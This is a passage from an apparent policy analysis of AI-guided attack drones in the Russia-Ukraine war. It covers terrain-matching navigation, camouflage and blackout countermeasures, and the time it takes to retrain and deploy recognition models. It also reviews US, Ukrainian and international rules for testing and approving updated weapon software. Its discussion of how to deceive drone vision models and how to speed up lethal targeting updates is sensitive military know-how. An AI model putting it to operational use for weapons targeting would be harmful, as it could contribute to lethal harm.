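Here δ measures how badly the old map predicts the view from the drone's true position, and Δ_like measures how badly the map's prediction for the wrong position matches that same view. If D is positive, the drone becomes more certain of its true position as it flies. If D is negative, each new picture tends to shift its estimate towards the wrong position, and a detour can't help if D is negative everywhere the drone can reach.

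A defender could therefore try to increase δ by changing how the true place looks, or reduce Δ_like by making another place resemble it. This is camouflage and decoys applied to landscapes, and is probably much harder to arrange. A Geran-5 variant has a range of 1,000 kilometres, and the defender doesn't know where its checkpoints are. If the defender changes one, the drone only has to wait for the next. Interference would be most useful near the target, where the drone makes its final correction.

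No published test appears to have deliberately altered terrain to deceive a drone that navigates this way. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management* (2026) lists attacks on object detectors, trackers and obstacle avoidance, which use the camera for other purposes. The disaster results are the closest evidence, but that damage wasn't designed to mislead a drone, so a well-designed deception could do more harm with fewer changes.

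Ukraine is already considering turning off lights as a simpler countermeasure. Beskrestnov told 24 Kanal in October that street lamps were clearly visible to Susanin at night, and that warm lamps also gave off heat the drone could detect. Mukhina (2026), in *Russian "Susanin" drone component may push Ukraine into nighttime blackouts*, reported that roads and highways might go dark first if Russia began using the system on a large scale. By mid-November, the Kyiv region was bringing back recommendations to reduce lighting.

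It is unclear how much a blackout would help. Kryzhanivska describes Susanin as mainly a daytime system that works poorly in the dark, which seems to conflict with Beskrestnov's warning. The version of the Geran-5 that Ukrainian intelligence examined had a two-band camera, so the two accounts may describe different equipment. Ivan Kyrychevskyi, a military analyst, told 24 Kanal that there was no clear answer on how well a blackout would work. He added that Ukrainian pilots hunting drones at night also need to see the ground.

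Engineers are working on ways for drones to find their position in darkness and over changing landscapes. *Structure-Aware Matching for Robust UAV Thermal-to-Satellite Geo-Localization* (2026) matches thermal images to ordinary satellite pictures, which would make switching off lights less useful. Drones can also compare the ground with maps of buildings instead of photographs. *Large-Scale Geometric Map-Based Localization of UAVs in GNSS-Denied Urban Environments* (2026) notes that such maps are often less affected by changing seasons, but contain less detail and cause problems when they are incomplete.

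The next source of position data may be the Earth's magnetic field. Ukrainian intelligence found an American magnetic sensor on the Geran-4, where it reduces gyroscope drift, according to the Ukrainian news digest h.ua. Navigating by magnetic maps would be a further step that requires Russia to collect a large amount of data first. Stanovych (2026), in *Russia's newer Geran attack drones already carry cameras that read the ground*, reports that Russia is studying the idea. If it works, it will not be affected by a blackout or fresh snow.

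### The fibre-optic alternative

A fibre-optic drone unwinds a thin cable behind it to carry the pilot's commands and the video, so it has no radio link to jam. Schwennesen says such drones have become a substantial and growing share of attack drones, especially in heavily jammed areas.

The cable also removes much of the need for a recognition model. The pilot sees the target until impact and can adapt to a new disguise without waiting for a model update. A good dummy may fool him, but he can fly around it for a closer look.

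The cable limits the drone's range, payload and freedom of movement. The drone has to carry the whole cable from take-off, so each extra kilometre adds weight that could have gone to the battery or the explosive. Trees and sharp turns can snag the cable. A cable would be no use to a Geran flying hundreds of kilometres, or to a Hornet attacking trucks far behind the front. A cable-guided drone also needs a pilot for the whole flight, while one operator can supervise several drones that have recognition software.

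Makers have tried to recover some of the lost space. According to Schwennesen, Russian crews reportedly put explosives inside the cable spool's hollow core, while Ukrainian engineers were experimenting with putting electronics there. The Ukrainians argued that the surrounding fibre would weaken an explosion.

Cable control and onboard guidance can also work together. A Swedish article on kkrva.se points out that newer flight software could keep a drone flying in the same direction after its cable is cut. Adding a target lock could let it finish the attack. Such a drone would need its onboard guidance only in an emergency, so an outdated recognition model would matter less.

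### Reported cycle times

People often give a single figure for how long a fix lasts. Air Commodore Blythe Crawford of the Royal Air Force told a conference that a team releasing version 1.1 had eight weeks before it needed version 1.2, according to Breaking Defense's *'They're also learning'* (2023). At the same conference, the Ukrainian reserve officer Iaroslav Kalinin said whatever he showed the audience would be obsolete within two months. Both were speaking mainly about drones and the radio signals they depend on.

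Satellite-guided weapons have had some of the sharpest declines in accuracy. Isegoria's *the peak efficiency of a new weapon system* (2024), a blog post, quotes a statement to the US Congress by Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank. He said the Excalibur artillery shell hit its target 70 percent of the time when Ukraine first used it, and 6 percent of the time after six weeks. A Washington Post report carried by the Sun Journal describes confidential Ukrainian assessments that the shell's hit rate fell below 10 percent "over a period of months". The Kyiv Post, also citing the Washington Post, reports that the hit rate of JDAM guided bombs dropped within weeks of their first use in February 2023.

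Online.ua's *Russia's army adaptes to Western weapons on battlefield in Ukraine* reported that a radio lasts about three months before it needs reprogramming or replacement. More recently, TechRadar's *Ukrainian UAV expert warns US off-the-shelf drones will fail to survive EW* cited an officer in Ukraine's Azov corps who said that equipment that works one month may need significant changes soon afterwards.

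| Component | Side using it | Reported time | Source and date | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drones and radio links | Ukraine | 8 weeks | Breaking Defense, late 2023 | time between versions |
| Drone types | both | 2 months | Breaking Defense, late 2023 | shelf life |
| JDAM bomb | Ukraine | "within weeks" | Kyiv Post, on early 2023 | fall in hit rate |
| Excalibur shell | Ukraine | 6 weeks | Isegoria, 2024 | fall in hit rate |
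| Excalibur shell | Ukraine | months | Sun Journal, on 2023 | fall in hit rate |
| New weapons in general | not specified | 2 weeks | Isegoria, 2024 | countermeasure delay |
| Radios | not specified | 3 months | Online.ua, undated | shelf life |
| Control and flight software | Russia | 2 weeks to a month | kkrva.se, 2024–25 | time between releases |
| Chinese antennas on the Geran | Russia | 2 to 3 months | CSIS, on 2025 | time between designs |
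| Geran satellite receiver | Russia | 1 week | CSIS, on October 2025 | installation to shootdown |
| Modified attack drones | Ukraine | about a month | TechRadar, 2026 | shelf life |

The table has fewer independent sources than rows. Two figures come from the same conference and two from the same Washington Post report. The three-month figure for radios may also be Patt's, since it appears in Online.ua between a discussion of his views and his two-week figure. The officers gave rules of thumb. The two accounts of Excalibur differ on how quickly the shell failed.

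The rows also measure different things. Russian developers who release software every two weeks may be adding a feature or fixing a bug while the previous version still works, so a short release interval doesn't prove that each version stops being useful quickly. Weapons that suddenly stopped working also attract more attention than those that kept working for a year, so the published examples probably make the typical cycle look shorter than it is.

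### What they suggest about recognition models

There is far less data on how long it takes an enemy to counter recognition models. Even the striped trucks don't give us a time, because nobody has shown that the stripes worked.

The delay is probably longer for recognition than for radio. A jammer operator can see at once whether a drone has lost control, and can try another frequency against the next one. Camouflage takes longer to test, and it protects only the vehicles that carry it, while a successful jammer setting protects everything within range. Camouflage should also usually reduce performance less than jamming did with Excalibur, because those shells all depended on the same weak satellite signals.

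The time needed to correct a model is harder to infer from these examples. A new frequency may require only a changed setting, but a new antenna has to come from a factory. A recognition model needs no new part, but its makers need pictures of the disguise and time to train and test the correction. Using the eight-week figure for both would make the alternating-moves formula seem more precise than it is.

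In practice, jamming limits how long some drones can go without a software update. If crews have to change a drone's radio software every month or two, they can install a new recognition model at the same time. A model that would have lasted six months may then get several updates before anyone finds a disguise that defeats it.

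## How Ukrainian drone makers update their software

Crews can install a new recognition model when they update a drone's radio software, but only if the model's maker has one ready. Several people have said that Ukrainian drone software changes every week or two. If they meant radio settings, recognition models may change less often, because retraining a model takes far more work than changing a setting.

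### Who says updates are weekly

David Petraeus, a retired American general and former CIA director, gave the shortest figure in an April 2026 interview, saying that software updates came in less than a week and hardware changes every few weeks (Ma, 2026, *Ukraine will have the most important defense industrial base*). He was praising Ukraine's arms industry as a whole and did not name a product. In a Foreign Affairs essay, he and Isaac Flanagan put the interval for software at two weeks, according to the Ukrainian news site Hvylya. Both figures could be right if engineers finish an update in under a week and release one every two weeks, but they may just be round numbers.

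In another interview, *“Software-Defined Warfare” Has Arrived*, MacAlpine asked Petraeus to describe the new era of warfare. Petraeus gave the example of a radio that its users can reprogram to change the frequency or the encryption, which suggests what kind of software he had in mind. He added that AI was only starting to play a part.

DevDroid, a Ukrainian maker of armed ground robots, updates its robots remotely every few weeks, according to RBC-Ukraine's *NATO impressed by Ukrainian combat robots, praise their key battlefield edge* (2026), which relays a Business Insider report. The company says it can test a new feature with a military unit and install it on every robot within a week. DevDroid is advertising its own product, but the process it describes is believable. The updates add features and fix bugs, and the article doesn't mention retrained recognition models.

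Companies that sell guidance for attack drones are vaguer about how often they update it. Yaroslav Azhnyuk of The Fourth Law said in 2024 that his company was continuously refining its guidance modules, according to a profile in the newsletter Ukraine's Arms Monitor, which gives no interval. CSIS found that Ukrainian engineers frequently retrain recognition models to keep up with decoys and camouflage, but doesn't say how frequently. There is good evidence that makers retrain their models, but the one-week figure comes from statements about other software or about software in general.

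Frequent releases also don't guarantee a short update lag. A company that releases a new version every Monday can still take six weeks to correct a particular fault, because each release contains only what the engineers have finished. The weekly schedule ensures only that a finished correction goes out within seven days.

### From a missed truck to a labelled picture

If Russian crews start hanging a new kind of net over their trucks, a Ukrainian model that used to find those trucks may begin to miss them. Someone has to notice this before the model can be updated. The drone has often crashed out of radio contact, so its crew can't easily tell whether the net, the weather or a fault in the drone was to blame. A second drone can help by watching the attack. *Inside Ukraine’s AI-Enabled Drone Campaign Targeting Russian Logistics Deep Behind The Lines* (Altman, 2026) includes an interview in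 which an officer in Ukraine's Azov corps described a video of one fixed-wing drone observing a target while another hit it.

A drop in the hit rate can be detected quickly only if the new net is common. For example, drones might normally hit 70 percent of the trucks they attack, but only 30 percent of those with the net. If every truck has one, about ten attacks give an 80 percent chance of detecting the drop. If only one truck in ten has one, the overall hit rate falls to 66 percent, and the same chance of detection requires about 1,050 attacks. Ukraine was using about 110 Hornets a day in the summer of 2026, so it could collect that many results in ten days, but only by pooling reports from every unit.

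A soldier who sees a drone fail to detect a truck covered with netting can report the problem after a single flight, but this helps only if the maker listens. Mykyta Puz, who deals with technology companies for the Azov corps, told Euromaidan Press (2026) that he judges a company by how open it is to feedback, good or bad, and how quickly it adapts.

The maker then needs pictures of the net. The Defence Ministry's systems analyse more than 100,000 drone video feeds a month (Antoniuk, 2026, *Ukraine to give Britain access to battlefield data to train AI*), so some drone has probably filmed it already. Finding that footage is harder, because the old model is bad at spotting trucks under this net. According to CSIS, software in the ministry's video-streaming system ranks feeds with a lot of activity first and feeds over fairly empty fields last. A field of well-hidden trucks could therefore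 end up at the bottom of the list. Human operators still do most of the classifying and logging, and they may recognise a truck that the software missed.

The ministry also says these systems help identify about 70 percent of enemy targets in real time. The figure is for video analysis done on the ground, not for the small models on attack drones. It can't be a detection rate for all Russian equipment, because nobody can count the targets that both people and software missed.

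Next, people draw a box around each truck. Todd Humphreys told RFE/RL that new paint would require thousands of images, and a new net probably would too. At 30 seconds an image, five people can label 3,000 in five hours. Getting enough variety is harder. A hundred seconds of video contains 3,000 frames, but if they all show one truck from one side, the model may learn to recognize only that truck in that afternoon's light.

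Building a whole training collection takes far more labour. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence says in *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models* that its model-training platform, Avengers Labs, has 5 million labelled battlefield frames. At 30 seconds each, labelling them would take about 42,000 hours, or more than 20 years of full-time work for one person. The common labelling rules also save work, because developers can add new images without relabelling the old ones.

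The Avengers team discovered early in the war how quickly footage can lose its value. In 2022, it trained models on video from fixed cameras along major roads. The Russians hadn't tried to fool the models, but after they retreated from northern Ukraine, their vehicles no longer moved freely past such cameras, and the models became less useful. The team had to start collecting drone footage, in which the angle, resolution and vehicle size all varied.

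### Why makers train small models

Retraining is probably the quickest step. By Manson's account, it took the Americans one night with Project Maven.

Ukrainian developers generally train small models for particular tasks instead of one large model for everything. A small model can run on a cheap chip, and engineers can retrain it quickly. CSIS also reports that the Avengers team got much more accurate results on drone footage with several small models, each for one type of footage, than with a single comprehensive model. A model for one camera at one altitude doesn't have to recognise both a truck that fills the frame and a truck the size of a dot.

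A small training set also makes new examples count for more. Training minimises a model's average error across all its images, and 3,000 pictures of netted trucks among 5 million images count for only 0.06 percent of that average. The model could get every one wrong and its average error would barely rise. If developers select 50,000 pictures that match their drone's camera and add the 3,000 new ones, the netted trucks make up almost 6 percent. Developers of a large model can give new pictures extra weight, but too much weight may make the model worse at recognising ordinary trucks.

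The drawback is the work of maintaining all these models. If ten types of drone each carry a different model, the same net may require ten rounds of retraining and testing, although the developers can reuse many of the labelled pictures.

### Checking the new version

Developers then test the model on images it hasn't trained on, because a network can do well on familiar pictures just by memorising their details. The Avengers team uses a separate validation set for this, which includes camouflaged and netted tanks.

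A good score on the existing validation set shows that the new version can still handle the disguises in that set. To test whether it also recognises trucks under the new net, developers have to add pictures of that net, which should show different trucks from the ones used in training. Neighbouring video frames are almost identical, so a model trained on the odd-numbered frames and tested on the even-numbered ones will score very well even if it can't recognise other netted trucks. But each netted truck set aside for testing leaves one fewer for training, which is a problem when the maker has footage of only a few.

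The new version may also need official approval before units can use it.

### Drones already in storage

DevDroid can send its robots new software in minutes because they have a data link. But a new attack drone usually sits switched off in a box until a crew needs it. An update may also have to pass through several organisations. The Fourth Law supplies modules and software licences to government customers and to more than a dozen drone manufacturers, and more than 30 Ukrainian military formations use its guidance system, according to Ukraine's Arms Monitor.

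If an army has 10,000 drones in storage and a technician needs five minutes to update each one, updating them all takes about 830 hours of work. Ten technicians could finish in ten or eleven working days if all the drones were in one warehouse. It would take longer if the drones were spread among a hundred units, and some crews might unknowingly fly the old version.

Units with their own workshops can do some of this work. The Azov officer told Altman that every unit should have a laboratory to reconfigure its drones, and that Ukrainian units had modified the Hornets themselves for long-range attacks. The modified Hornets went through about a month of tests before their first combat use in January or February 2026.

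When a military unit changes a drone's parts, later updates can become harder, since a model that works well with the original camera may do worse with a replacement. ZIR's maker told CSIS that fitting its recognition module to a new type of drone takes several weeks to a month because each type needs manual adjustments. Installing a new model on a drone that already has the module should be much quicker, unless the unit has changed the parts around the module.

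The table gives illustrative times for the whole process.

| Step | Quick case | Slow case | Main cause of delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing the failure | 2 days | 3 weeks | few trucks have the net |
| Collecting and labelling pictures | 3 days | 2 weeks | little usable footage |
| Retraining | 1 day | 3 days | many separate models |
| Checking | 2 days | 1 week | faults that require another attempt |
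| Installing | 3 days | 4 weeks | old versions in storage |
| Total | 11 days | 73 days | |

With a countermeasure delay of six weeks and the earlier hit rates of 70 and 30 percent, the average hit rate is 62 percent in the quick case and 45 percent in the slow case. Faster computers could save at most three of the 73 days, while promptly updating the drones in storage could save several weeks.

### Zvook's week

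The clearest published timing for a software update comes from Zvook, a Ukrainian network of microphones that listens for drones, cruise missiles and other aircraft. According to CSIS, when a new type of drone appears, the team needs about a week to collect enough recordings to train its model to recognise the sound. It then updates the software at all the stations remotely.

The week covers only collecting the recordings. The full update takes longer, but CSIS doesn't say how long the training, checking and upgrade take. The latest events in its study are from December 2024, and the team may have become faster since then.

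Zvook's stations are easier to update than attack drones because they stay connected. Each has a microphone, a curved mirror that concentrates sound and a computer the size of a shoebox. The stations need a working data link to send detections to Delta, the Ukrainian military's shared digital map, where they typically appear within 12 seconds. The team can use such a link to collect recordings, send out new software and restore the old version remotely if the new one is faulty.

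The stations also survive to record the next drone. A new Russian drone may fly past dozens of them, and investigators can later confirm its type from the wreckage. An attack drone sees a disguised truck once, and then its camera and computer are usually destroyed. Reconnaissance drones fall in between, because they often return and their crews can copy the footage and install new software before the next flight.

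Zvook probably also has an easier recognition task, because a drone's sound depends largely on its engine and propeller. A factory can't redesign those every week, while a truck crew can change a net overnight. But Ukrainian crews keep many radars off until Zvook raises an alert, so a drone the model misses may pass without anyone switching on a radar.

### Sharing the footage

The Defence Ministry lets drone makers use its images to train their models, so they spend less time searching for suitable ones. According to CSIS, a company can request footage that matches its drone's camera, resolution and flight altitude, then train its model inside the ministry's protected system without exposing sensitive data.

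In 2026, the ministry opened this system much more widely. In March, Mykhailo Fedorov, then defence minister, announced access for allied countries (The Star, *Ukraine opens battlefield data access to allies' AI models*, 2026). In June, the ministry said more than 100 Ukrainian companies had access to another collection, Brave1 Dataroom, which includes ordinary and thermal images of aerial targets (*Over 100 Ukrainian companies are already leveraging Brave1 Dataroom*). Those images are mainly useful for interceptors that hunt other drones.

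According to DroneXL (2026), an agreement signed in Kyiv on 24 August made Britain the first foreign partner with access to Avengers Labs. A month later, Mukhina (2026) reported in *Ukraine is opening access to 5 million frames of real combat* that up to 12 British defence companies may train models there and that the data stays inside the protected system.

Access to the platform's labelled pictures could save a company building its first model years of labelling. A company that already has a good model and needs to correct it for a new camouflage net benefits more from recent pictures than from a large collection. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence describes the data as continuously updated, but a better measure of its usefulness for updates would be the number of days between a drone filming a new disguise and the labelled picture appearing on the platform.

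A shared collection can also give different models the same blind spot. If it contains no pictures of a certain net, every model trained on it may miss trucks under that net. This reduces the protection Ukraine gets from having many different models. But once one team adds labelled pictures of the net, all the companies that share the collection can use them.

### Project AMMO

The United States has tried to shorten the same process for underwater drones that search for mines. The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), a Pentagon office that brings commercial technology into the armed forces, runs Project AMMO with the Navy. DIU director Doug Beck told a conference that, under the old process, when the software on an underwater drone called Lionfish needed correcting, people removed the software, mailed it to engineers and got it back six months later (Taylor, 2024).

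The published times for the project measure different things. Defense Daily's figure comes from *Navy, DIU Tout Fast-Paced Retraining Of Automatic Target Recognition For UUVs*, an article about a naval exercise in autumn 2023. gCaptain, a shipping news site, reported a similar improvement. Domino Data Lab, one of the software's suppliers, gives separate figures for retraining and deployment on its marketing pages.

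| Source | What became faster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Daily | model updates | 6 months | a few days |
| gCaptain | deployment | 6 months | less than a week |
| Domino Data Lab | retraining | 12 months | 6 days |
| Domino Data Lab | deployment | 6 months | 6 days |

Defense Daily describes the change as a 97 percent reduction, which would cut the original six months to about five and a half days, so this figure and Domino's six days for deployment may well come from the same measurement. If retraining and deployment each take six days and happen one after the other, a correction takes 12 days. Domino's starting figure of 12 months for retraining fits poorly with Beck's story, in which the whole round trip took six months.

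Much of the improvement probably came from better connections and organisation, since replacing mailed software with remote updates requires no advance in machine learning. The Navy now sends new models to the drones remotely when they surface, according to gCaptain. Sailors also review the images that the drones collect, and their corrections can provide labels for the next round of training. An attack drone that explodes on its target cannot receive later updates or bring back images for review.

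The Navy faces both natural and deliberate distribution shift. Alex Campbell, who leads the DIU's work with the Navy, said that the seabed in the Red Sea looks different from the seabed off Hawaii, and that the AI must also adapt to changing enemy tactics, according to Latent AI, another of the project's suppliers. But an enemy can't change the appearance of a mine already on the seabed in response to a new model as easily as a crew can change the appearance of its truck.

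Axios' *Domino snags $16.5 million AI deal amid Pentagon software push* (2025) reports that Domino received $16.5 million in 2025 for work that was expanding beyond mines. In 2026, the Navy signed a $99.7 million deal with the company for work intended for the Strait of Hormuz, according to Tom's Hardware's *US Navy signs deal with AI firm for training underwater drones*. That article still describes learning new mines in days instead of months as something the deal would make possible, so the fast updates at the 2023 exercise may not have become routine across the fleet. The figures on update speed also don't show whether the updated models find more mines.

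### Blurred video and rare disguises

The analogue cameras on many Ukrainian drones have poor resolution, a problem that makers can't entirely solve through better organisation. In an analogue picture 720 pixels wide with a 90-degree field of view, a seven-metre truck 500 metres away covers about five pixels. A person labelling the picture may not be able to tell whether the truck has a net, or even whether it is a truck. In a digital picture 1,920 pixels wide with the same field of view, the truck would cover about 13 pixels.

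Sharper pictures from reconnaissance drones can help train a targeting model, but a model trained only on them may do badly with a blurred analogue feed. Developers can blur the pictures before training to resemble the feed. They can also paste a new net onto pictures of other trucks, which reduces the number of real examples they need. They still need real footage for testing, because a simulated net won't sag, gather mud or move in the wind quite like a real one.

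A disguise is also rarest when it first appears, which is when a correction would be most useful. Makers who wait for hundreds of examples give the disguise time to spread, but a model retrained on pictures of three trucks may recognise only those three.

### Russian developers adapt too

Petraeus told MacAlpine that both sides were innovating and that Ukraine tended to be a little ahead in certain categories. Russian developers have released radio and flight software about as often as Ukrainian companies and their supporters say Ukraine does, but the pace of those releases doesn't show how quickly Russian units can find a disguise that defeats a recognition model.

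The Azov officer's dates suggest that Russia responded to the Hornet more slowly than it first appeared. He said in June 2026 that his corps had been receiving the drones for almost a year. If the striped trucks were a response to the Hornet, they appeared about four months after the long-range attacks began and nearly a year after the first deliveries, rather than within about three months. The interval of nearly a year only partly reflects Russian speed, because the unmodified Hornets had a range of about 50 kilometres and could not threaten trucks far behind the front.

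Russian engineers have since captured a Hornet and taken it apart, but they didn't have the software that makes it work, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia captures Hornet AI drone that Ukraine uses to cut logistics*. They therefore couldn't use it to test disguises. The Ukrainian guidance system VGI-9 is also protected by a PIN, which the crew must enter before each mission to activate the targeting function.

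Some Russian countermeasures can stop a drone even when its model recognises the target correctly, so the model's makers have no error to correct. The officer said that Russian forces were hanging anti-drone nets far behind the front and posting people with shotguns every 50 metres along critical roads.

He also said that none of these measures was effective yet, and that his side roughly knew what Russia would try next and had already prepared responses. An officer would be unlikely to tell a journalist anything else, so his statement is weak evidence. But if developers have already trained and checked a version against the next disguise, the update lag is only the time needed to notice the disguise and install that version.

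## What weapons rules require when software changes

A model version trained and checked in advance may still have to wait for approval. Armies approve weapons based on tests, and a retrained model can behave differently from the one that passed them. The United States has published detailed rules for this situation. They bind American forces, so Ukrainian units can update their American-made Hornets without following them. Ukraine approves new drones quickly but has few written rules about autonomy.

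### Directive 3000.09

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, distinguishes autonomous from semi-autonomous weapons by who selects the target. Once activated, an autonomous weapon can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets an operator has selected, although its software may find and propose targets and steer the weapon on the final approach. A drone with target lock is therefore semi-autonomous, and so is a Hornet whose operator picks from the trucks its software flags. The operator must select a particular vehicle or group of vehicles, not just a category such as "tanks" or even one model of tank, so a drone sent to destroy any tank it finds along a road is autonomous.

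Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before use. Semi-autonomous weapons don't need this review, and neither do certain supervised defences, such as a system that shoots down drones attacking a base. But the military must test changes to both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons.

After the initial operational test, a trial under realistic conditions, testers must check later changes to confirm that "critical safety features have not been degraded". This is a regression test, although the directive doesn't use the term. Testers must use the best methods available and automate the work where they can, for example with simulations.

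They also have to look for new operating states. A drone's states might include searching, tracking, waiting for the operator and attacking. If a software change adds a state, the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), who oversees realistic trials of major weapons, can order extra tests of that state. If the change affects how the drone moves between states, for example by letting it attack without waiting for the operator, the director can order a new trial of the whole weapon.

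Retraining a model to recognise striped trucks doesn't add any states to the drone's software. The drone still searches, proposes targets and attacks in the same order, but it may now propose a market stall with a striped awning. Testers who check only the states would miss this fault, so they also need to test what the model recognises. The directive requires "appropriate" testing of each change but sets no deadline or minimum number of images or flights.

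An approved autonomous weapon needs another senior review if a new version's algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ substantially from those covered by the earlier approval. The directive doesn't define "substantially", so officials have to use their judgement. They could avoid many repeat reviews by approving a broad scope at the start, such as "trucks in any paint", but they would need test results that support it.

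The table applies these rules to some likely changes.

| Change | Tests | New senior review |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining an operator-controlled drone on striped trucks | yes | no |
| Retraining an approved autonomous drone on striped trucks | yes | only if it exceeds the earlier approval |
| Adding a new type of target to an approved autonomous drone | yes | probably |
| Letting an operator-controlled drone select its own targets | yes | yes, unless an exemption applies |
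| New enemy decoy, same software | if monitoring shows a need | no |

Under the rule in the last row, the armed services must monitor whether changes in a weapon's surroundings call for more tests, even if the software hasn't changed. An army therefore can't avoid retesting simply by freezing its model.

The directive also treats slow updates as a safety problem. Testers must confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram a weapon's algorithms on new data. Before approving an autonomous weapon for use, the senior officials must verify that engineers can correct unintended behaviour promptly.

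The deputy secretary of defence can waive the senior review in urgent cases. The waiver doesn't cover the separate section on testing, so the military would still have to test the change. The Emerging Technology Observatory, which tracks AI legislation, summarises a provision requiring the Pentagon to tell Congress about each waiver within 30 days, including the reason and expected duration.

Outsiders can't easily tell how strictly officials apply these rules. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that the Pentagon has revealed little about which weapons have gone through the review.

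### The rewrite ordered in 2026

President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) on 5 June. It gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and required a review every year after that. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December, so the 2023 text is the latest public version.

The memorandum orders agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but it also requires rigorous testing. Agencies must ensure that no company can materially modify an AI system that American forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. A drone maker therefore could not send a retrained model straight to American units, even if its data link made that easy. The memorandum also gave officials 120 days to submit standard methods for testing AI in national security, including methods for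 systems already in service.

Congress may limit how far the Pentagon can loosen the rules. In June, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would turn the directive's review process into law and specify criteria for testing, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). If the bill became law, the Pentagon could not drop the review by rewriting its own directive. The draft largely follows the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, a bill by two Democratic senators, Coons and Reed (2026), but the committee's Republican majority accepted it.

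The draft would also create a database of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. If the database included the software version involved in each incident, it could show whether faults become more common after updates.

The same draft would make DOT&E responsible for ensuring that these weapons work against opponents who adapt. But in May 2025 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to cut its staff by about half, to 46 people, and the Pentagon's latest budget request would reduce its funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association. The armed services run many of the tests themselves, so a smaller office would not necessarily delay every update. But the office sets the standards for testing changes, and it would have fewer people to notice when a service had tested too little.

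Testing more often does not have to slow testing down. In *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, compared the Pentagon's policies with the practices of leading companies. GAO found that companies bring complex products to market quickly by testing them repeatedly during development, and it made 13 recommendations. A drone maker that tests each change as it is made has less to check at the end.

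Eisner (2026), in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, describes an October GAO report in which officials said that AI projects did not always follow the Pentagon's AI guidelines closely. The projects GAO surveyed included target recognition and software for seeing through camouflage. The guidelines are broader than Directive 3000.09, so the finding doesn't prove that anyone skipped a test the directive requires.

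The Pentagon is reorganising to deploy drones faster. A new Autonomous Warfare Command is due to begin work by October 2027, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). Its mission includes helping the forces adapt, and officials want Congress to let it buy equipment itself. If the same command bought drones, updated them and decided when they were ready, it could act quickly, but it would also have a reason to test them less strictly.

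The Pentagon has changed other procedures too. Rules on AI-assisted software development took effect on 8 September (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*). In November, Hegseth issued a corrected version of a memo meant to shorten approvals for weapons that shoot down drones (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). Faster programming and purchasing can shorten the update lag, but testers still have to look at the same number of trucks.

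### Ukrainian codification

Ukraine's main approval route is codification, in which the defence ministry registers a product and admits it to military use and purchase. The ministry approved 140 drone systems in the first nine months of 2024, or about one every two days. Its August 2026 figure of more than 70 systems with AI or computer vision covers systems in combat use rather than approvals over a period, so it can't be used to judge whether approvals have become faster.

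CSIS reports that Ukrainian authorities also codify guidance modules separately from the drones that carry them, using NATO standards. To speed up purchasing, they have set guidelines for integrating these modules. Separate codification suits companies like The Fourth Law, which sells the same guidance to many drone manufacturers.

It is less clear when a change requires new approval. Unlike a new airframe, a retrained model doesn't visibly change the product, because the module keeps the same name, weight and connectors. DevDroid says it can test a new feature and install it on every robot within a week, and military units modified their Hornets themselves. Either such changes don't need a new codification or the ministry can approve them within days. These examples suggest that makers have considerable freedom to update software, but they don't establish the rule for a recognition model.

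An updated drone must still follow the ministry's rules, which prohibit fully autonomous operation and require a human to verify targets in the final stages of interception, according to UNITED24 Media's August 2026 article *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* The article also says that Ukraine has no official policy on deploying AI-driven autonomous weapons, and CSIS found no definition of such weapons in Ukrainian law or policy. An update that removed the operator's decision would clearly violate the ministry's rules. But without a definition, it is harder to classify a drone that keeps its operator informed and attacks unless he objects.

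### When an update makes a weapon new

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires states that study, develop, acquire or adopt a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Ukraine and Russia are both parties to the protocol. The United States is not, but Directive 3000.09 requires legal reviews when the military buys or modifies autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons.

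Article 36 doesn't define what counts as a new weapon, so it is open to argument whether a drone with a retrained model is one. A lawyer could argue that the weapon is the drone and its explosive, and that retraining only helps it find the same targets, just as armies don't repeat a rifle's legal review when they fit a better sight. The counterargument is that a recognition model, unlike a sight, may determine which objects a drone attacks, so new parameters can change whether the drone can distinguish soldiers from civilians, which is one of the main questions in a legal review.

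The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) supports a broad reading. Its 2006 guide recommends reviewing weapons that a state has modified after an earlier review. Reviewing every retrained model could overwhelm the lawyers. If a review took a month and a new version came out each week, about four newer versions would be out by the time the lawyers finished.

A more workable test is whether the update changes the facts the earlier review relied on. Suppose lawyers approved a drone partly because its model rarely flagged civilian trucks. That finding still holds if an update teaches the model to recognise striped army trucks and it still rarely flags civilian ones. If the update instead trains the model to find military cargo in civilian trucks, the finding no longer holds, even if fewer lines of code change. To apply this test, the makers must measure the model's mistakes on civilian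 vehicles every time they retrain it, as well as how many targets it finds.

### Alliance rules and international talks

In 2021, NATO members agreed on principles for the responsible use of AI. The reliability principle calls for testing and assurance within a system's defined uses throughout its life cycle, so it covers changes made after approval. The Pentagon's principles contain nearly the same commitment. But under these principles, each country decides how much testing an update needs. The European Union's AI Act has detailed rules for civilian systems but exempts AI used exclusively for military purposes.

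The main global talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its members endorsed 11 guiding principles in 2019. These call for human responsibility throughout a weapon's life cycle and restate the duty to review new weapons, but don't specify which software changes should trigger a new review.

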